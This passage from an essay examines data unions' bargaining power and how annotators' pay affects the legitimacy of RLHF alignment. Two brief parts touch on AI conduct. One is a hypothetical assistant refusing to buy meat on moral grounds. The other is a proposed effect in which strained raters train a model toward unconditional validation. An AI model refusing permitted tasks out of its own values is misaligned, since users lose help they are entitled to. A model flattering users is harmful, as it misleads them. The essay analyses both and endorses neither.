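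Strikers could also give their data to a competitor. Under the same formula, withholding 20% of the data would lower a large company's performance by 6.5% to 10.6%, while a rival that started with no data and received that 20% would reach 45% to 62% of the large company's performance. A company may fear a stronger competitor more than a slightly worse model, though the rival would need enough computers to use the data.

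### Obstacles to bargaining

Members of a data union can't withhold data that companies already have, such as old blog posts, by striking, so unions have more to offer when companies want data that doesn't exist yet. In August 2026 Meta released a coding agent that costs much less for customers who let the company train on their work, Axios reports. A single programmer can only accept or decline that discount, but a large group could ask for a bigger one.

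A union of people with common data has little bargaining power unless nearly all of them join, because the developer can get similar data from the others. Suppose 1,000 people write about tomatoes, and a model is worth 100 with data from any two of them, 60 with data from one, and nothing with data from none. A union of 998 has no bargaining power, because the developer can use the two writers outside it. A union of 999 can withhold 40, and only a union of all 1,000 can withhold the full 100. A botanist with the only records of certain alpine plants, which add 20 to the model's value, can withhold that 20 by herself. Jia and colleagues propose "dynamic data unions" that form around the needs of a particular training task, which makes more sense than trying to sign up everyone who has ever posted online.

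Developers can also use free public datasets or text written by AI models, which limits what a union can charge. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think synthetic data can't fully replace real data on unusual cases and new subjects, which is another reason for unions to organize around rare material.

Data unions face a free-rider problem even when they succeed. If a union persuades a chatbot company to stop training on medical conversations, every user benefits, including those who never joined, so someone facing a $10 membership fee may prefer to let others pay it. *Le Monde*'s journalists, who won a quarter of their paper's licensing revenue, had the advantage of an existing union and a single employer, whereas chatbot users usually don't know each other.

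A single member can also hold out for more. Suppose 100 patients have a rare disease and a buyer will pay $100,000, but only for a complete set of records. The last patient to agree could demand most of the money. A majority vote would prevent this if it bound her, but in Europe she could still refuse consent. The simplest solution is for the buyer to accept any 95 of the 100 records, so that no single patient can block the sale.

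Nesta also worries about cost and turnout. If a union collects $5 a year for each member and spends $3 on accounts, payments and negotiation, only $2 is left. If 2% of a million members vote, a majority of 10,001 can decide what happens to everyone's data. Delegates could help, provided that members follow their work closely enough to replace bad ones.

People gain little from joining a data union until many others have joined. Nesta compares this to asking British drivers to switch to the right-hand side of the road one at a time. Driver's Seat gave drivers a reason to join early, because they could use its app to track their mileage and expenses before the group had any bargaining power. Unions that are useful to early members are more likely to grow.

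## How annotators' pay bears on the legitimacy of alignment

Data unions bargain for their own members, but underpaying the people who rate a chatbot's answers might also wrong its users, because the raters help decide how it treats them. If a company says its model follows human values, but the model learned those values from people who earned $1.50 an hour and couldn't risk annoying a client, users may have a complaint too.

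Legitimacy is the justified authority to decide how an AI system behaves toward the people it affects. A model can behave well even if the people who shaped it lacked that authority. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) separates alignment, or whether a system pursues the right aims safely, from who had the right to set those aims. Social media companies, for example, gave people far more ways to publish and organize, but the public still asked why a few firms should make the rules for speech.

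Abiri measures legitimacy by whether people believe power is rightful. By that measure, a newspaper story about badly paid raters could damage a model's legitimacy even if the pay did not affect the model. It is harder to say whether low pay gives people a good reason to reject a company's authority, and that depends on the raters' role.

### Three jobs a rater could be doing

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

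- **Extension.** Raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. If the designers think a rating is wrong, they can simply overrule it.
- **Evidence.** Raters tell the designers something they don't already know. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or it may be what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.
- **Authority.** Raters have some right to decide because they stand for the wider public. Coyne calls them a "mini-legislature", whose choices give the company a reason to act even when it disagrees.

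Companies seldom say which role they intend annotators to play, but their methods give clues. The OpenAI researchers behind the InstructGPT model wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That is a sensible way to hire people to apply the researchers' own views, but a terrible way to choose people with the authority to decide what a model should value. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't select them for agreement. Coyne interprets this as treating the workers as a source of evidence. Jury learning, a research method that lets a developer choose which groups of raters decide and in what proportions, comes closer to giving raters authority.

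Coyne recommends matching the role to the question. Low pay can then do a different kind of damage in each case:

| Question for raters | Role Coyne recommends | What low pay could damage |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension | Little beyond the raters' own welfare |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | The care and expertise behind the answers |
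| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? | Evidence about a community | The range of people who answer |
| Should the chatbot take a stance on a political controversy? | Authority | The raters' independence from the company |

### Raters who speak for the company

If raters only apply the designers' views, underpaying them is unfair to them but doesn't make the model less legitimate. A government that underpays the clerks who type its laws owes the clerks money, but the laws are still valid. Paying raters more wouldn't make the model more legitimate either. If InstructGPT's raters had earned $100 an hour, the model would still have reflected the preferences of OpenAI's researchers, and anyone who objected to a few researchers deciding would have had the same reason to object.

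Leo XIV wrote that no competitive advantage should rest on hidden exploitation, and a user who agrees with him has a reason to avoid a model built on badly paid labor. She has the same reason to avoid a shirt made in a sweatshop, even though a shirt has no authority over anyone. She can refuse to benefit from a wrong without denying that the company had the right to set the model's behavior.

Coyne sees an advantage in extension because responsibility stays with the company. A company can lose this advantage by misdescribing what its raters do. For example, it might hire only people who agree with its staff, then answer complaints about political bias by saying that thousands of independent people rated the answers. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", because the company appears to hand over responsibility that it has kept. Many data workers sign strict confidentiality agreements,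 which make the company's account harder to check because the people who know how the ratings were made can't talk about it. The company can fix this by describing the raters' job accurately, but not by raising their pay.

### Whether more money buys better ratings

If raters' judgments are treated as evidence, raters' pay matters to users when it changes the quality of those judgments. The best experiments on this studied older kinds of crowdwork, not chatbot rating.

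Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, asked 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to proofread articles containing 20 planted typos. Everyone was offered 50 cents. Some workers learned after accepting that they would also get a $1 bonus whatever they did, and others that they would get it only if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. Both groups found 1.3 more typos on average than workers with no bonus. Tripling the pay therefore improved the work modestly, and the conditional bonus did so for less money because not everyone earned it.

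Fear of rejection mattered about as much as the extra dollar. On Mechanical Turk, a client who rejects work doesn't pay for it, and the worker's approval rating drops. When the researchers promised to accept work from anyone who found at least one typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos. The same worry about displeasing the client that makes a proofreader more careful could make someone rating political answers try to guess the client's politics.

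Earlier trials had mixed results on whether pay helps. Mason and Watts found that higher pay made people do more tasks but not do them better. Shaw and others compared 14 incentive schemes and saw little difference, though the bonuses were only 3 cents on top of 30 cents. Ho and colleagues explain this by saying that bonuses help only when they are big enough to notice and effort improves the result. They tried four tasks, and bonuses helped only on those where people who spent longer did better.

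Extra effort improves ratings only some of the time. A nurse who spends ten more minutes on a long answer about burns may catch a dangerous mistake. A person deciding whether a chatbot was too evasive about a politician has no specific error to find, so extra time may only tire them.

The closest recent experiment is about preference ratings, but it doesn't compare pay levels. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, hired 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two answers in nine tasks. Two of the nine were test questions with known answers, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the test questions looked like all the others. For the other 45, they included an instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers then checked how each person did on the remaining seven:

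| Type of test question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told the rater what to choose | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

A gap of 11 points on seven questions is less than one question per person, and with groups this small the result could easily have been different. The experiment suggests that realistic test questions identify careful raters somewhat better. It can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everybody was offered the same bonus.

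The study also measured "accuracy" narrowly. The researchers used only questions on which an AI model was more than 90% sure which answer people had preferred in the original dataset, so raters counted as accurate if they agreed with an earlier rater on an easy case. That is a reasonable check for laziness, but a company that used the same kind of bonus on contested questions would be paying raters to agree with answers it already had. Coyne warns against checking raters this way when the aim is to learn what a community thinks, because disagreement is then part of the information.

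*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether a rater's answers are consistent with each other, which allows unusual opinions as long as the rater applies them consistently. A company could tie pay to this check and still get honest disagreement, though a rater could pass by being consistently careless, for example by always preferring the longer answer.

### Raters who contradict themselves

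Many raters would fail a consistency check. In *Position*, a paper at a major machine learning conference, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

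Some inconsistent ratings are hard to explain as a change of mind. One person saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a request for help dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. The researchers sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and concluded that in 57% of them the rater had no real preference to report. In another 32%, the rater seemed to be making up a view on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can look balanced one day and evasive the next.

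These inconsistencies affect what a model would learn. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A company that kept every rater would train a more permissive model than one that removed the inconsistent ones.

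The study didn't compare pay, so it can't show that low pay caused the inconsistency. Age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of it, and it persisted among people who passed attention checks. Higher pay also wouldn't give raters an opinion about a message like "Hi there!" Part of the 13-point gap may come from how raters use the scale. Someone who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 has almost no room to be inconsistent, so strict raters will tend to look more reliable than they are.

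Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out unreliable raters would produce a better model. Whether filtering is appropriate depends on the raters' role. If they provide evidence about facts, it makes sense to drop the unreliable ones. If they are supposed to have authority, dropping them takes votes away from people who lean permissive, and we don't disqualify voters for changing their minds.

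### Random mistakes and shared ones

Careless ratings do less damage than ratings that are all biased in the same direction. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a rater who either judges properly or picks at random, and they cite several datasets in which more than 20% of preferences were noise. If 70% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B, and a quarter of all ratings are random, the recorded share for A is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 50%, or 65%. A is still preferred, but by a smaller margin than among careful raters.

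Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, raise the more worrying possibility that stress or distress pushes many raters in the same direction. They propose that people worn down by their work may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and that a model trained on their choices would learn to answer that way.

In a simple model, if a share f of ratings comes from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of preferring the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference shifts toward that answer by f × δ. If 20% of ratings come from strained raters and δ is 15 percentage points, an evenly split choice becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not change that split.

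Training can then amplify a small preference. If annotators prefer the comforting answer 53% of the time, the reward model scores it about 0.12 higher than the other answer. The last stage of training multiplies the odds of the model giving the comforting answer instead of the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The odds rise by 13% when λ is 1 and more than triple when λ is 0.1.

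These are illustrations, because nobody has measured f or δ for people who rate chatbots. Most of the evidence that data work causes lasting strain comes from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they can't show the effect in any particular model. Vendors could test the hypothesis by comparing the same rater's choices on similar topics early and late in a shift. If the choices didn't drift, that would count against it.

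Even if the effect is real, a raise might not fix it. Low pay could contribute by making people work long hours, in which case a higher rate would let them stop earlier. But it wouldn't make the material they read less distressing.

### Who signs up at a given wage

Pay also determines who becomes a rater, which can change a model even if every rater is careful and honest. In a hypothetical city, 60% of adults can earn more than $10 an hour at other jobs, and 70% of them want a chatbot to answer frankly about drugs. Only 40% of the other adults do. Across the city, 58% favor frank answers (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40%). A company that pays raters $5 an hour recruits only from the second group and concludes that most people oppose frank answers.

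Statisticians can correct for some of the skew in who signs up by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but not if nobody from a group signed up. British reformers in the 1830s made a similar argument about Parliament, which paid its members nothing, so only people with other income could afford to serve. Low-paid rating work has the opposite bias because it draws people with few other options.

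A higher wage is only a partial answer. Even if a $50 rate attracted everyone in the city, the company would still choose among the applicants. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, point out that even a worldwide pool would include only people with the skills, equipment and opportunity to do this work. A company that wants to know what the public thinks has to select people at random and pay them enough that they can take part.

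### Guessing what the client wants

Low pay is most serious if raters are supposed to have authority. Coyne thinks a group of raters could have it if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the company agrees to be bound by their judgments. One objection is that raters answer to the company, so they can't have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments are supervised by independent agencies they created, and that a company could likewise keep its distance once it has set up the process.

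Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, using 210 sets of task instructions and 55 interviews, 41 of them with workers. The instructions imposed the client's way of classifying the world, and poverty and dependence left workers with little choice but to follow them without question.

Other fieldwork supports this. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), people at two annotation companies defined quality in roughly the same way, as "doing what the client expects". Annotators there also thought the client knew best because it understood the product and they didn't. Raters can hardly set rules for a chatbot's users if nobody has told them what they are deciding.

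Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues conclude from findings like these that raters have an incentive to submit the values they think their mostly American or Western employers want, regardless of their own. If they are right, raters recruited in fifty countries could all be guessing what the same company in California wants.

The evidence that low pay and insecure work lead annotators to hide their moral opinions is indirect. The fieldwork mostly studied data labeling, where the job is to follow the client's categories, and it predates the boom in chatbot ratings. It shows people obeying instructions rather than hiding moral opinions. In *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), annotators with full-time jobs also rarely questioned the power that managers and clients had over how they interpreted the data, so steady employment alone doesn't remove deference. A direct test would ask the same people the same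 contested questions twice, once as a paid task and once in private, and vary their pay and how easily they could be dropped.

Deference would also make raters' judgments weaker evidence. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on why majorities can be reliable. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 instead guess what one client wants, their majority is no more reliable than a single guess.

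Higher pay could even make raters more deferential. Suppose raters lose their place if they disagree with the client too often. A rater who could get $10 an hour elsewhere risks $2 an hour by saying what she thinks if she earns $12, but $40 if she earns $50. Economists have long argued that paying above the going rate makes workers more obedient because they have more to lose.

American federal courts pay jurors $50 a day, which is less than eight hours at the federal minimum wage, and hardly anyone thinks this makes their verdicts illegitimate. Jurors are chosen largely by lot, a judge can't fire them for voting the wrong way, and they aren't hoping to be hired again. So decent pay is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. It does help an annotator who depends on the income to judge independently, provided that her pay doesn't depend on her answers and she can't lose the work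 over a contested judgment.

An annotator who accepted a low wage out of need may be owed more, as the scholastics held, but any say she has over the people who use the chatbot she helps train doesn't come from her contract. Those users didn't agree to anything when she signed it, whether she signed happily or in desperation.

### Whether anyone thinks raters are representatives

Developers can reply that they hire raters to do a job and don't claim that raters represent the public. Steingrüber and Baum support a version of this reply. They divide alignment into a normative problem, deciding what an AI system should do, and a technical problem, getting it to do that. RLHF belongs to the technical side. It can carry out rules chosen by a parliament, a panel of philosophers or a chief executive, so criticizing it for being undemocratic misunderstands its purpose.

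This is a good defense for a company that has made the decisions elsewhere. But instructions are often too vague for raters to carry out anyone's decisions. InstructGPT's raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that a person reading this couldn't tell whether to apply company policy, her own opinion or her community's standards. When Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret such words themselves, the crowdworkers were deciding part of what the model should do, though nobody had given them the standing to do so.

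Low pay weakens a company's claim to legitimacy only as far as that claim depends on the raters. A company that says "our staff decided this, and here are the rules" should still pay its raters fairly, and it should justify to the public why its staff get to decide. A company that says "this is what people prefer" invites questions about which people, how it chose them, and what would have happened to them if they had disagreed, and a rate of $1.50 an hour is evidence about all three.

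### Panels, assemblies and published rules

Steingrüber and Baum explain why someone might want the public to decide how AI systems should behave. Reasonable people disagree about this and nobody can prove who is right, so a company can't justify its choices just by saying they are correct. Giving everyone affected a say might justify them. Otherwise, users have to live by values they don't share, as when an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for moral reasons.

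They also point out that this is coercion only if you have no alternative. If you can buy the meat yourself or switch to another assistant, the refusal is no worse than a vegan supermarket's refusal to sell meat. By this reasoning, competition between differently aligned models can serve some of the purposes of democracy. It helps people less when their employer, school or welfare office has chosen the model for them.

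Public deliberation has its own problems. Someone has to decide who votes and how before any vote, and people can object to those rules too. The principles a diverse public can agree on may also be too general to govern a chatbot. If an assembly agrees only that the chatbot should be fair, designers and raters will have to work out what is fair in thousands of cases, which raises the same questions about them again.

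Collective Constitutional AI, an existing method, gives the public a more definite role. As Coyne describes it, an outside group chosen to represent the public writes a list of principles, and an AI model applies them to answers during training. Authority is easiest to defend when it rests with a group like this, which is representative and knows what it is deciding.

A panel needn't be expensive. Paying 1,000 randomly chosen people $25 an hour for ten hours of reading and discussion would cost $250,000, half the price of what Lambert calls a small contract for comparison data. Organizers, translators and childcare would add to that. Unpaid panels would be cheaper, but they would skew toward people with free time.

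Publishing the rules is easier still, and several companies do it. Abiri thinks published principles, stated reasons and appeals all make private power less arbitrary. The best-known example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts and explains its rulings. But a well-run appeal shows that Meta followed its rules, and the person appealing may question why Meta should make the rules at all. Abiri wants institutions the public already recognizes to help write the rules in terms local people understand, with an impartial way to challenge the results.

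These approaches can be combined. Steingrüber and Baum lean toward hybrids of expert and public judgment, and Coyne recommends separate training processes for separate questions. The nurse could then rate answers about burns for an expert's wage, while a panel chosen by lottery decides what the chatbot should say to people who ask about assisted dying.

Having a representative assembly write an AI system's principles doesn't make the annotators' pay fair. If the assembly wrote excellent principles and workers earning $2 an hour applied them to a million answers, the workers would be extending the assembly's judgment instead of the company's. The public would have little to complain about on its own behalf, but the workers' complaint about their pay would be just as strong.

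### When a model does the rating

Developers increasingly ask an AI model to compare answers, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs a tenth as much as human ranking. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), which looked at labeling more generally, estimated that using models was 100 to 1,000 times cheaper. In its tests, workers on Mechanical Turk scored 0.07 on a scale of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while models agreed strongly with experts and with each other. Models have improved a great deal since then.

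Low pay may have led raters to use AI before developers intended it to play a part in the ratings. Suppose a task pays 10 cents and takes three minutes to do properly, which comes to $2 an hour. A rater who pastes the answers into a chatbot and copies its choice in 20 seconds makes $18 an hour. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues warn that underpaid workers have reason to do this, and that a company can then train a model on the model's own preferences while believing they came from people. Raising the price per task to 50 cents wouldn't remove the temptation, because honest work would pay $10 an hour and using the chatbot would pay $90. Paying by the hour would remove most of the temptation.

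Openly replacing raters with AI models ends the wage problem by ending the job, which is worse for some workers. It also limits pay for those who remain. If a model can produce an equally good rating for a cent, a human rating of that kind adds about a cent of value, and even a perfectly competitive market would pay no more. Replacing raters doesn't change what companies already owe them. AI judges have often learned from earlier human ratings, and anyone who was underpaid for those is still owed the difference.

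Replacing raters with AI feedback doesn't remove the legitimacy problem. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of AI feedback, the company writes principles and a model judges which answers fit them. On Coyne's analysis, the principles extend the designers' views, while the model's sense of what a word like "harmful" means comes from the text it trained on. So the judgments that raters used to make now come partly from people like the nurse and the gardener, whose old posts helped teach the model how people use such words. Nobody chose them to represent anyone, and they didn't know they were shaping these judgments.

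An AI judge can be a good replacement for raters who apply a company's views to new cases, since it is cheap and doesn't get tired. Its answers can also be good evidence, at least where someone can check them against experts or real public opinion. But it can't replace raters whose judgments count because of who they are. If a model could predict exactly how a panel of 1,000 citizens would vote on a question about assisted dying, the company would know their opinions but still wouldn't have asked them.
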